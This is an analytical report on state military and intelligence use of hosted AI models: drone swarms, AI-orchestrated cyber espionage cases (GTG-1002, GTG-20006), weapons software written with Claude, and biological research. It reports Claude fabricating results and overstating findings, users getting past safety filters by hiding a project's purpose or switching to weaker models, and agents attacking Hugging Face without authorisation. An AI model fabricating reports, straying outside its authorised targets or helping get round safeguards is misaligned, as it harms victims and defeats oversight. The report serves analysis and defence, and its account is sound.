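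DIU did not name the companies it selected, so most of what is known about them comes from Bloomberg's anonymous sources and a bid document Bloomberg obtained. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Made Pitch In Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud*, a reprint of a Bloomberg report, SpaceX and xAI won a place with a joint proposal, and two groups of defence companies that listed OpenAI as a partner also won places. Applied Intuition leads one of these groups, and its bid assigns integration to Sierra Nevada Corporation and the drone-control software to Noda AI.

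OpenAI's technology would only turn voice commands into digital instructions, and would not fly the swarm, connect to weapons or choose targets, according to an earlier Bloomberg report in the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon's drone swarm competition* (2026). A diagram in the Applied Intuition bid gives OpenAI's software a broader label, "command-and-control", and places it between the operator and the machines. The two descriptions are compatible if the model passes on orders without adding to them, but a diagram cannot show whether it does.

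OpenAI's spokesperson called its involvement "cursory" and said that its partners had chosen to use its open-source model. OpenAI was not expected to provide its most advanced models. The choice of model matters more for the value of remote access than the exact division of labour, because a contractor can download an open-weight model and run it on a command vehicle, whereas OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon keeps its hosted models in the cloud. If this bid wins, it will be evidence that a swarm can use a language model, but not that it needs a hosted frontier model.

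Other developers sought a larger role. SpaceX and xAI are working together on the whole project, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*. Anthropic proposed that Claude both translate the commander's intent and coordinate the fleet. Under its proposal, people would oversee the system, and AI would not be used for targeting. A person familiar with the bid told Bloomberg that Anthropic did not think this crossed its line on fully autonomous weapons, because a human could still monitor and stop the system. The Pentagon did not select the bid, and Bloomberg could not determine why.

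Some defense officials told Bloomberg that generative AI should only translate commands and should not control how drones behave. The distinction is clear for an order to move every boat five kilometres east, which needs little interpretation. The contest's guidance for companies also includes an order to hold position and save battery "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". Carrying out that order requires a definition of a threat and instructions for what the drones should do when one appears. If the commander has not supplied these, the model must either prompt the commander for them or fill them in itself, and filling them in goes beyond translation.

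The guidance also limits how far the software can rely on a hosted model. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* quotes a requirement that the orchestrator work with intermittent connections, and a warning that it may eventually have to run without the cloud. Software that calls a hosted model could meet the requirement if the vehicles kept following their last orders when the connection dropped. It would need a local model to run without the cloud.

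No results are public. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that the contest was supposed to last six months, but on 19 November the department said only that the programme had advanced and that it would publish results at the end. ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* reports that evaluators have tested the entries live and looked at whether they reduce the operator's workload. The department has not said which companies remain, how often their software misinterpreted an order, or whether any of them used a hosted model.

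A separate Pentagon experiment on 8 January, Swarm Forge, gives some idea of what drones can do together without a language model. In a short video, one drone leads three others, which hit three simulated tanks at almost the same time. The narrator says that the leader identifies what to hit, but Auterion, the company whose software coordinated the drones, told Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated the targets. Neither account mentions a language model. TechRadar's *The Pentagon wants swarms of voice-controlled AI drones* cautions that drones still can't swarm dependably in battle, partly because jamming and limited bandwidth make it hard for them to coordinate.

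### Hosted models as pilots and commanders

Civilian researchers have published the kind of results that the Pentagon has not. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) at NAVER Cloud, part of a South Korean internet company, had ten models control drones, mostly in simulators but also in real flights. Four were hosted frontier models, and the rest were much smaller open models.

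At each step, the model received an instruction such as "go to the white car", a picture from the drone's camera and its own last five actions. It could choose a point in the picture to fly towards, turn the drone, pause to think, or report that the drone had arrived. Ordinary software converted the choice into a position, and the drone's flight software flew the drone there. The model therefore chose the steps and part of the path, but played no part in keeping the drone stable.

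Gemini 3.7 Flash did best in the simulator, completing 64 percent of its 160 single-drone flights. The best open model without extra training, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, completed 39 percent. The test did not include Qwen3-VL-235B, the much larger open-weight model that did well on satellite images, so the gap between hosted models and the best open-weight ones may be smaller than 25 percentage points.

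The hosted models typically took between 1.4 and 3.5 seconds a step, in which time a drone flying at 20 metres a second would cover 28 to 70 metres. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the slowest, reached 88 percent of visible stationary targets but only 55 percent of moving ones. GPT-5, the fastest of the four, did slightly better on moving targets. Park and colleagues attribute this to the delay. That is plausible, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because Qwen3.5-27B took only a second a step and still fell from 60 percent on stationary targets to 25 percent on moving ones. Each percentage is based on 40 flights, so some of the differences could also be due to chance.

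The hosted models were much more useful when they directed other models than when they flew the drones themselves. In a second set of simulated tasks, one model had to manage four drones. Gemini 3.7 Flash succeeded in 50 percent of the tasks when it flew all four itself, and in 93 percent when it wrote instructions for four copies of a faster Google model, Gemini Robotics-ER 2, which each flew one drone. The hosted models took about seven seconds to produce actions for four drones at once, so the fleet moved about eight times a minute. With a separate model flying each drone, it moved 29 times a minute, because the directing model only had to revise the plan every few steps.

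The hardest task required planning. The drones had to find three signs and read the number on each, and then one drone had to enter the corridor marked with the sum. Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5 each succeeded in eight of ten attempts as commander. No other model succeeded more than four times, and Qwen3.5-27B never did. Ten attempts is a small sample, and few military missions resemble adding up numbers on signs. Still, this is the best evidence so far that a frontier model can add something to a group of drones that a small model cannot.

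Training can make up for a model's small size when the task is flying a drone. Park and colleagues trained a model with only two billion parameters on examples of drone actions, which raised its success rate in the simulator from zero to 31 percent. On a real drone, it outperformed the frontier models. But the same training apparently made it much worse as a commander, a role in which its success rate fell from 33 percent to 3 percent.

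### Models on the drone and on a nearby server

The trained model took 0.6 seconds a step in the simulator, but it ran on a data-centre graphics card that a small drone could not carry. *A Hierarchical Onboard Vision-Language-Navigation Framework for Aerial Robots in Complex Environments* (2026) reports on drones that ran their model onboard, on a small Nvidia computer called the Jetson Orin NX. The drones followed instructions successfully in 91 of 101 real-world trials.

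On that computer, a two-billion-parameter model took 0.032 seconds to generate each token, and a larger one took 0.110 seconds. At those speeds, a 30-token instruction to the drone would take about one second with the small model and 3.3 seconds with the larger one, which is nearly as long as the slowest hosted model took for a step. Running a model on the drone removes the need for a connection, but it doesn't necessarily make the answers faster.

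Success rates vary widely between experiments. *OpenFlyV2* (2026) tested a model running on the same type of computer aboard a DJI M30T, a Chinese-made drone. An operator told the drone to fly to one landmark, or to two in order, and then left it alone. The model, which had not been trained on real flights, succeeded in 48 of 100 flights. The flights, at university sites and in a Shanghai park, suggest that a commercially available drone can carry such a model. They tested ordinary navigation, so they are not evidence of what the Chinese armed forces have tried.

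In *AirNav* (2026), a specialised model completed 53 of 200 real navigation tasks (27 percent), more than OpenAI's GPT-4o. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the comparison is weak evidence about today's hosted models. The three systems' success rates of 90, 48 and 27 percent cannot be used to rank them, because each team set its own tasks and decided what counted as success.

The model can also run on a nearby computer. In *AeroAct* (2026), a small drone sent its data over a local network to a server, which took about 0.8 seconds to work out what the drone should do. The drone flew to a foam mat in a laboratory, where a motion-capture system tracked its position. An army could put a similar server in a vehicle. The drone would then not need a long-distance link to a commercial cloud, but it would still need a radio link to the vehicle.

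### Jamming and predictable behaviour

Faster models will shorten the delay, but even an instant answer is useless if the drone can't receive it. The Pentagon is already buying drones that can finish an attack without a link. Military Times' *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition* (2026) reports that it has ordered 14,000 from Neros Technologies, which won one category of a recent Pentagon drone competition. Neros says its winning design can fly itself to a target the operator has selected, and calls this critical where the enemy blocks communications. The company is promoting its own product, but its reasoning agrees with the contest's guidance on working without the cloud.

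Jamming is less of a problem for the top two layers. A planner can use a hosted model at headquarters before the drones take off, when a delay of several minutes may not matter. Sending a revised plan during the flight takes far less bandwidth than sending video. A 2,000-character plan is about 16 kilobits, which is what a 5-megabit-per-second video feed sends in about 3 milliseconds, so the plan could get through during a brief gap in the jamming. The hosted model would still need recent information from the drones to revise the plan sensibly.

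Commanders also need to know what the drones will do, and language models can mistranslate an order. Suppose a model translates 98 percent of orders correctly and an operator gives 20 orders in a mission. The chance that all 20 are translated correctly is 0.98²⁰, or about 67 percent, so about one mission in three would include at least one mistake. Ordinary software can catch some mistakes by rejecting any waypoint outside the permitted area, and a restricted language like TypeFly's makes such checks easier. But these checks cannot catch a plan that sends a drone west instead of east if both directions are allowed. To catch that mistake, the operator has to see the plan on a map and approve it before the drones move, which uses up some of the time that voice control saves.

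A new version of a model may also interpret the same order differently, so there is good reason to insist on a fixed version. The version can stay fixed even if the model isn't on the drone. Anthropic, for example, cannot change a model after delivering it to the Pentagon's classified networks.

Better hosted planners could therefore soon be useful for preparing missions and dividing work among many drones, where the experiments suggest that frontier models have an advantage. They will do much less for a drone that is already being jammed, which needs an onboard model or simpler software, and instructions for what to do when the link fails. The contest's guidance also requires the operator's screen to show accurately how much contact remains, "preventing false assumptions of control".

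## State cyber operations run through hosted models

A drone cannot use a hosted model when an enemy jams its radio link. Hackers seldom have this problem, because they usually need a network connection to reach their target anyway, and they can use the same connection to reach a model.

State hackers work largely with text and code. They type commands, read the replies, search programs and settings for weaknesses, and sort through any documents they find. A coding agent already works in much the same way, and a delay of a few seconds from remote access hardly matters.

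Mistakes are often easy to discover, too. An attacker can test a password that a model has supposedly found by trying to log in, which is much faster than having a linguist check a translation. The attacker also often loses little when an attempt fails. If an attacker tries 30 organisations and each attempt independently has a 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 percent. A spy agency that would accept access to any one of several ministries can therefore use a model that fails most of the time.

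The main drawback for a foreign state is that the supplier can read its requests. These may contain the names of targets and stolen passwords and files, so a supplier that notices an attack can close the account and also warn the victims.

### GTG-1002

In September 2025, Anthropic noticed a group using Claude to break into computer networks. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It calls the group GTG-1002 and attributes it to the Chinese state, but has not published its grounds for the attribution.

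The group had built a program around Claude Code that divided each operation into small tasks and gave them to several copies of Claude. The program connected Claude to security-testing software, most of it open source, and kept records so that work could resume after a break of several days. Claude surveyed networks, looked for weaknesses and tested them, then searched stolen data for useful intelligence. It wrote up each stage so that another operator could take over.

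People chose the targets and approved the move from surveying a network to attacking it, the use of stolen credentials to go further, and the final choice of data to take. In one example, Claude worked for 1 to 4 hours and the human operator for 2 to 10 minutes. In another, in which Claude extracted a database, it worked for 2 to 6 hours and the operator for 5 to 20 minutes.

Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The group therefore had to check every result, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Fabrication is probably less of an obstacle in hacking than in intelligence summaries, because a false credential fails as soon as someone tries it.

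The operators had deceived Claude about the purpose of the work, but the sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. Over the next ten days, the company banned accounts as it found them and notified the authorities and affected organisations. These steps may not have removed the intruders, because Anthropic found signs that the group had already passed access to the organisations' networks to other teams, who could have continued without Claude.

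### The 80 to 90 percent claim

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work in the campaign, based mainly on the speed and pattern of the requests. At the busiest times, thousands of requests arrived at several per second, faster than anyone could type. Claude also took in far more data than it wrote out, which suggests it was analysing stolen files rather than explaining things to a person.

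Security specialists were sceptical, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*. Dan Tentler, co-founder of the security company Phobos Group, wanted to see logs and asked why the models gave these attackers what they wanted 90 percent of the time when other users got refusals and nonsense.

His request for logs is reasonable, because Anthropic published none and its account of the case lists no technical traces that other companies could look for in their own records. But when he questions the 90 percent, he mistakes Claude's share of the work for its success rate. Claude could have done 90 percent of the work and failed at most of it, which is roughly what Anthropic describes. If a "handful" means five, the attackers breached about one target in six.

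Bob Rudis of GreyNoise Intelligence, another security company, accepted that AI speeds up attacks for a "tiny fraction" of adversaries and probably lowers their labour costs. He thought the case mostly illustrated known trends, and suggested that hype was good for business. This is a fair objection to calling the campaign a turning point for all network defenders. But state intelligence services are presumably in that fraction, and cheaper labour is a substantial gain for a service short of skilled hackers.

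PC Gamer also noticed that Anthropic's website applied the figure to the whole campaign, while the full report applied it to "tactical operations". The narrower claim is easier to defend. People account for 1 to 14 percent of the time in the two timed examples, depending on which ends of the ranges one compares. But the examples exclude the time people spent choosing targets and building the program that controlled Claude, and perhaps some of the time they spent weeding out invented results.

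Anthropic also does not explain whether its percentage counts hours, requests or tasks. There is good evidence that nobody directed most of the individual steps, but it does not support a precise figure. It also does not establish how much more the group achieved than it would have with conventional tools, since ordinary scanning programs have sent many requests per second for decades. Claude added the ability to interpret the results and choose what to do next.

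### GTG-20006

The Russian case in Anthropic's September 2026 report involved more theft. Anthropic links the actor, which it calls GTG-20006, to Russian espionage. It says this attribution is consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western governments connect with Russia's foreign intelligence service. GTG-20006's targets were mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and included ministries, embassies, defence and intelligence bodies, and companies that make drones or their parts.

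CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* reports that the campaign hit more than 20 organisations. Anthropic words this more cautiously, because its count includes organisations that appeared in the actor's planning and reconnaissance as well as in live attacks. The count also seems to omit some organisations that the actor only scanned, since Anthropic mentions scans of more than two dozen Ukrainian government bodies.

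The actor copied whole mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components. It also stole a complete software development kit for a drone vision system and spent several days working out the system's design, its suppliers and details of an unannounced product. A hosted model helped the actor steal this onboard software, which a subscription to such a model doesn't include. The actor also took email records from at least eight organisations and more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority.

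AI agents prepared the fraudulent emails and the servers behind them, carried out parts of the intrusions, and organised hundreds of gigabytes of stolen material. Other agents watched for signs that security products had detected the actor's malware, and rebuilt it when this happened. Detecting a tool has given defenders time while attackers wrote a replacement. Anthropic argues that fast rebuilding removes this advantage, "at least in theory", but gives no figures for how long a rebuild took.

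A person still directed Claude inside victims' networks, but otherwise stepped in mainly to revise the agents' instructions. Anthropic says that in its cases generally, people continued to set the targets and review the stolen data.

Anthropic does not say how it discovered the actor. It also gives no examples of Claude's mistakes in this campaign, but the lack of examples is not evidence that newer models had stopped inventing results. Unlike GTG-1002, this case has some outside support, because Microsoft had published its own findings in July on one of the methods the actor used to reach hotel guests.

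A third group, GTG-10007, shows that such work may now require little experience. Anthropic traced it to Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, who probably live in Changsha. They targeted about 50 organisations around the world and ran agents that searched security products and network equipment for unknown flaws. One agent workflow produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Anthropic calls the operation espionage but does not establish that the students worked for the state, and the intrusions they carried out by hand were all against victims inside China.

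### Attackers whom suppliers do not catch

Anthropic can report only on attackers it catches using Claude. An intelligence service that runs an open-weight model on its own computers will not appear in any supplier's report, and neither will one that uses Claude carefully enough to escape notice. The published cases may therefore overrepresent careless groups. Anthropic also chose the most notable cases, which makes the average misuse look more sophisticated than it is. It has a commercial interest in the subject too, because it sells AI for cyber defence and promotes itself as a safety-focused company.

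A larger set of Anthropic's data has the same weakness. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 67 percent had used AI to write malware, but only 6.5 percent, or some 54 accounts, had used it to move through a network they had already entered. The proportions among all attackers could be quite different, because these figures cover only banned accounts. Mishcon de Reya thinks the data probably understate what the most capable attackers do, because those attackers have the most reason to avoid a monitored service.

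None of the cyber cases in the September 2026 report involved Mythos or Fable, Anthropic's most capable models. Strong safeguards may explain this, but for much of the period Mythos was available only to selected organisations, so fewer people could misuse it.

### Attacks on a simulated network

Tests avoid the problem of unseen attackers because the tester chooses the task and records every attempt. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, had Anthropic's Mythos Preview attempt a full attack on a simulated network. In April 2026 the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs, and in May a newer version completed it in 6 of 10.

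The improvement may be real, but ten runs are too few to measure it well. If nine successes were split at random between two sets of ten runs, one set would have at least three more than the other about 37 percent of the time. The evidence is stronger that the model sometimes completes the whole attack, which matters for an attacker who can try again.

Attackers can't always try again on a real network. Suppose a model succeeds in 30 percent of attempts, and defenders notice half of the failures and shut the attacker out for good. The chance of ever getting in is then 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5), or about 46 percent. For a model that succeeds 60 percent of the time, the chance is 75 percent. On a simulated network with no defenders, either model would succeed eventually.

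The designers of a simulated network also have to include a route through it, or the test would measure nothing. A well-maintained real network may have no such route, or only one that depends on deceiving an employee. An attacker using a commercial account has to get past the supplier's filters and monitoring throughout the operation. The tests are therefore better evidence of what a model can do for a state that has the supplier's permission to use it this way.

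### Access for defenders

Several governments have that permission, mostly for defence. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 40 organisations early access to Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing, and withheld the model from everyone else because of its offensive abilities. Members mainly used it to search their own systems for flaws. Britain's cyber agencies said they had access through the AI Security Institute, according to Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026).

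Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks, was not on the original access list. By mid-June it had full access to Mythos Preview but no clear White House guidance on using it, according to DiMolfetta's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026). In July, Paganini's *CISA Deploys Anthropic’s Mythos AI to Hunt Vulnerabilities in U.S. Government Code* (2026) cited a Reuters report that the agency was running the model on federal code to find flaws before foreign spies did.

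OpenAI has a similar programme, Daybreak, which gives approved defenders access to its cyber models. Daybreak members were among the first to receive GPT-6 Astra in September and could use it for authorised vulnerability research and security testing, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can detect high-severity security flaws*. OpenAI places Astra at its "Critical" level for cyber capability, according to Fadilpašić's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (2026). The White House reviewed the model before release under a voluntary scheme, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said officials had asked for no changes to its safety measures.

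OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists government customers for its cyber models, including NATO's Communications and Information Agency, the European Union's cyber agency ENISA, and the national agencies of France, Germany and Poland. Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation uses Daybreak to protect civilian infrastructure. OpenAI describes all of this as authorised defensive work but does not publish the contracts.

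NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month. A large token count can represent relatively little work, because an agent has to send its working material to the model again at every step. An agent that takes 200 steps and sends 50,000 tokens each time uses 10 million tokens on one task. At that rate, 300 billion tokens would cover 30,000 tasks, some of which may have produced no findings.

CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency team, used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in the software of MikroTik, which makes network equipment. MikroTik fixed them, and CERT Polska confirmed that the fixes stopped attacks it had already observed. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and its partner CERT-EU used models from OpenAI and other developers to look for flaws in 27 software projects. The software's maintainers assessed 88 of the suspected flaws and confirmed 95 percent. Reviewers may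 have raised that rate by discarding weaker candidates before reporting any, and it does not show how many flaws the models missed.

This work needs little more than access to the model and the code, and people who can test the findings. General access is also becoming cheap for US agencies. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models became available to agencies in August through a version of ChatGPT authorised for government work. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* announced free licences and half-price usage for American public bodies in September, and more support for their cyber defenders.

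A defender has to be sure that an agent tests only the systems it has permission to test. In July, roughly 700 OpenAI agents took part in an unauthorised attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for finding and fixing flaws. Riley (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model* that OpenAI built it to keep such research in scope. Johnson (2026) says in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* that OpenAI trained it to be more cautious about what the user intends. A state using agents to attack would have the same problem, because an agent that strays from its target could damage a hospital or a neutral country's network.

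### The NSA and offensive use

The US National Security Agency (NSA) looks for security flaws both to fix them and to exploit them, and the work of finding them is much the same in either case. According to Axios' sources, the agency was an unannounced member of the first group given access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, even though the Pentagon, which oversees the NSA, had moved to cut Anthropic off. TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* says that the agency tried the model on its own systems first and then looked for flaws in Microsoft's.

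The claim that the NSA also uses Mythos for attacks comes from the Financial Times. TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA* summarizes the newspaper's report, which said about six Anthropic engineers work inside the agency to guide the model's use and adapt it to particular tasks. One person close to the arrangement said Mythos would be useful for entering networks in countries such as China and Iran. It is unclear whether the NSA has used it in live operations, and the agency would neither confirm nor deny the report. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* has a more definite headline but relies on the same report, so it does not independently confirm the claim.

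The known terms for supplying Claude to the NSA would not stop the agency from using it to break into foreign networks. The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA* cites a New York Times report that a contract then close to completion barred the model from processing Americans' data. The contract apparently did not include the right to "any lawful use" that the Pentagon had demanded. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, personally approved the arrangement.

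According to the same New York Times report, the NSA had few alternatives to Mythos because its classified networks lacked enough of Nvidia's newest chips to run the latest models from OpenAI and others. Mythos could run on older chips. The Next Web adds that the White House approved a secret request for $9 billion to buy chips for the intelligence agencies. An agency that must keep its targets secret from the supplier therefore also needs the hardware to host the model itself.

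An agency's permission to use a model can also be limited to a single program. Parts of the NSA lost access to the newer Mythos 5 in June, after the government restricted exports of Anthropic's most advanced models. Those losing access included the agency's red teams, which attack its own networks to find weaknesses. They had been allowed to use Mythos only through Project Glasswing, according to a US official cited in Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). The agency may have kept earlier versions under other arrangements. By August, a senior official was saying that the NSA wanted access to "all" AI models, according to DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026).

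Senator Mark Warner said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. The official said that Warner had misunderstood, and that the remark concerned an authorised test of internal networks. Red teams in such a test may start with access that a foreign attacker would first have to gain, so their speed is poor evidence of how fast an outsider could get in.

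The US Army wants agents for targets that a hosted model would struggle to reach. Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026) describes ECHOTRIBBLE, a programme that The Intercept uncovered in documents for contractors. The agents must work with little human oversight, including on networks with no internet connection, and send as little as possible back to the Army. An agent that called a hosted model at every step would need a connection and would produce steady traffic that defenders could notice, so the Army would probably have to give each agent its own small model. It is not known whether the programme has produced a working tool.

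## Weapons engineering and scientific search

A hacker can often check a model's suggestion within seconds by trying it on the target's network, while a weapons engineer may have to build and fire a rocket to check one. Engineers who work for a state also have published papers, simulation software and experienced colleagues, so a hosted model is useful to them only for what it adds to these resources.

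### Weapons software written with Claude

Anthropic's September 2026 report includes six cases of people using Claude for conventional weapons work, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. Four of the cases involved developing weapons. According to Anthropic, the people in these four cases already had and understood the hardware and used Claude mainly to write software for it.

A cell in northern Yemen, which Anthropic does not link to any named organisation, was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a planned range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of other missiles. It used Claude Code in place of software engineers to write and test guidance software. The cell ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many requests but let others through, partly because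 the cell hid the software's purpose.

The cell test-fired a guided rocket and within hours asked Claude why the test had apparently failed. Anthropic has no evidence that the cell ever fielded a working weapon. But the cell had built a simulation toolkit that runs offline before Anthropic banned the accounts, so it kept some of what it had gained.

Part of the cell's software came from an open-source autopilot. An experienced engineer could have adapted it without Claude, but would probably have taken longer, and the cell may not have had one available. Anthropic judges uplift by the speed, scale and depth that a model adds. For this case, it charts the stages of development in which the cell used Claude. This shows where Claude helped, but not how far the cell would have got without it.

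In Russia, a small team that Anthropic believes were freelancers used Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones. The drones were meant to choose their own targets, including people, and to detonate without a human decision. The team tested the software in simulation and loaded some of it onto real circuit boards. It claimed to have money from the Ministry of Defence and other state bodies, which Anthropic could not verify. Each drone was to carry a small language model of its own, so Claude would have had no part in an attack. (The hackers in GTG-20006 took a shorter route and stole a drone maker's software.)

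The largest gain may have gone to a Chinese researcher whose product was entirely software. The researcher, whom Anthropic links to institutions including the Chinese armed forces' Academy of Military Sciences, had Claude build a program for planning how to jam radars and suppress air defences. The program had about 16 modules and went through 12 versions. Midway through development, the researcher changed its default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. Using such a program requires no manufacturing, but the quality of its advice depends on how accurate its assumptions about real radars are.

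The researcher also connected the program to a second model on an internal network. Anthropic does not say why. One plausible reason is that the second model could work with secret data that the researcher did not want to send to an American company, and Claude could write the program without seeing that data.

### Proposals, purchases and reading

The fourth development case mostly involved writing documents. A user probably associated with a Chinese arms manufacturer had Claude draft a specification and a proposal of more than 200 pages for a system to intercept torpedoes, apparently for the Chinese navy. Claude criticised each draft in the role of a hostile expert, and it also wrote parts of the control software. A better proposal may help the system win approval sooner, but sea trials are still the only way to find out whether it can stop a torpedo.

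A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find intermediaries in mainland China and Hong Kong who could supply European-made goods that Russia cannot buy directly. Claude drafted quote requests that hid the real customer and, with browser software, collected prices for about 40 items per tender. This replaced much of a clerk's work. The manager still needed a willing supplier and a successful delivery, and Anthropic does not say how many of the goods arrived.

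Another Chinese user, who claimed to lead a three-person team writing defence intelligence, had Claude search public sources on directed-energy weapons, which damage their targets with microwaves or lasers. The team drew on more than a dozen databases and produced a 23-page report for senior leaders. To try to identify the device one weapon used and its supplier, the team also had Claude assign probabilities to the candidates. Three people could have done this without a model, but they would have read much less in the same time. The guess about the supplier is the weakest part, because the leaders may have no way to check it.

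### Flight software in a simulator

The misuse cases don't show how good the models are at such work, so Anthropic tested them. Its paper *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) describes a test in which models wrote software to steer a simulated small drone into a vehicle. Each model had 12 launches per trial and could revise its code after each one.

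Opus 5 hit a parked, brightly coloured car in 80 percent of launches, compared with 15 percent for Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. Across all nine versions of the task, including those with moving vehicles, Opus 5 hit the target in 20 percent of 540 launches and Kimi K3 in 1.6 percent. No model was reliable when the vehicle was camouflaged, dodging or surrounded by decoys. In the easiest version of a second task, dropping a weight onto a marked spot, Kimi K3 succeeded in 83 percent of flights and Opus 5 in nearly all. A hosted model therefore offers little advantage over an open-weight one on easy tasks and a considerable advantage on harder ones, except where no model is reliable.

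Anthropic regards these scores as a floor because the models had no internet access, ready-made solutions or help from an engineer. That is reasonable as a claim about what the models can do, but the scores could easily overstate uplift, because an engineer without a model can also draw on existing work. Some Ukrainian drones, for example, already carry software that does roughly this job. Anthropic acknowledges that it did not measure uplift directly and that nothing replaces tests on real hardware.

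### Biological research for states

The same report describes five cases of biological research that could contribute to weapons. It does not name the countries or institutions, and Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists meant harm. A review of 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

In one case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Automated filters blocked this work on Anthropic's stronger models, so the researcher used two of its weakest. Anthropic estimates that the help was mainly clerical and covered data analysis, study design and ideas. In another case, Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application for a state-associated laboratory in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and experimental plan.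 The proposed research would study how poxviruses evade the immune system. The filters allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone trying to strengthen one.

A third application proposed changes to the chikungunya virus that could make it more dangerous. The work would take place at a military research institute. The filters blocked every exchange that Anthropic found about the proposal. Anthropic's Jacob Klein said the company did not know whether anyone intended to turn the research into a weapon, The Next Web reported. The service that had relayed the request later sent such prompts to more permissive models, and Claude helped edit further papers from the project.

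The last two researchers used Claude to study and redesign toxins in state-supported programmes, one of them explicitly to find painkillers and other medicines. The filters mostly did not block their work, because Anthropic designed the filters to stop novices from making known weapons, and these researchers were specialists looking for new compounds.

Such a search can produce far more candidates than anyone can test. A laboratory that can test 20 compounds a month needs more than four years to test 1,000, whether a model took an hour to propose them or a team of chemists took a year. The model speeds up the laboratory's work only if it ranks the good candidates near the top, and the laboratory finds that out by testing them.

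### The laboratory trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) is the best measurement of how much models help with laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. The participants had to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a virus. They got no instruction beyond safety training and a short course on using language models. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

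Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6 percent). One more success in the first group would have made the two rates nearly equal, so the result is no evidence that the models hindered people. It is also only weak evidence that the models did not help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 percent, and with so few successes the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

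Other results slightly favoured the group with models. About 69 percent of that group grew the cells, compared with 55 percent of the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a model makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices could not recognise these mistakes. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful source, probably because videos show how to hold and move things.

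A trained state scientist may get more out of the same model than these participants did, because the scientist can spot a wrong sequence and ask a better question. But the scientist already knows how to grow cells and has colleagues to ask, so the model has less to add. The trial can't show which effect is larger. It also supplied the materials and equipment, which a real programme has to obtain, and it used models that are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against using the trial as an estimate of the worst case.

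### OpenAI's model at Los Alamos

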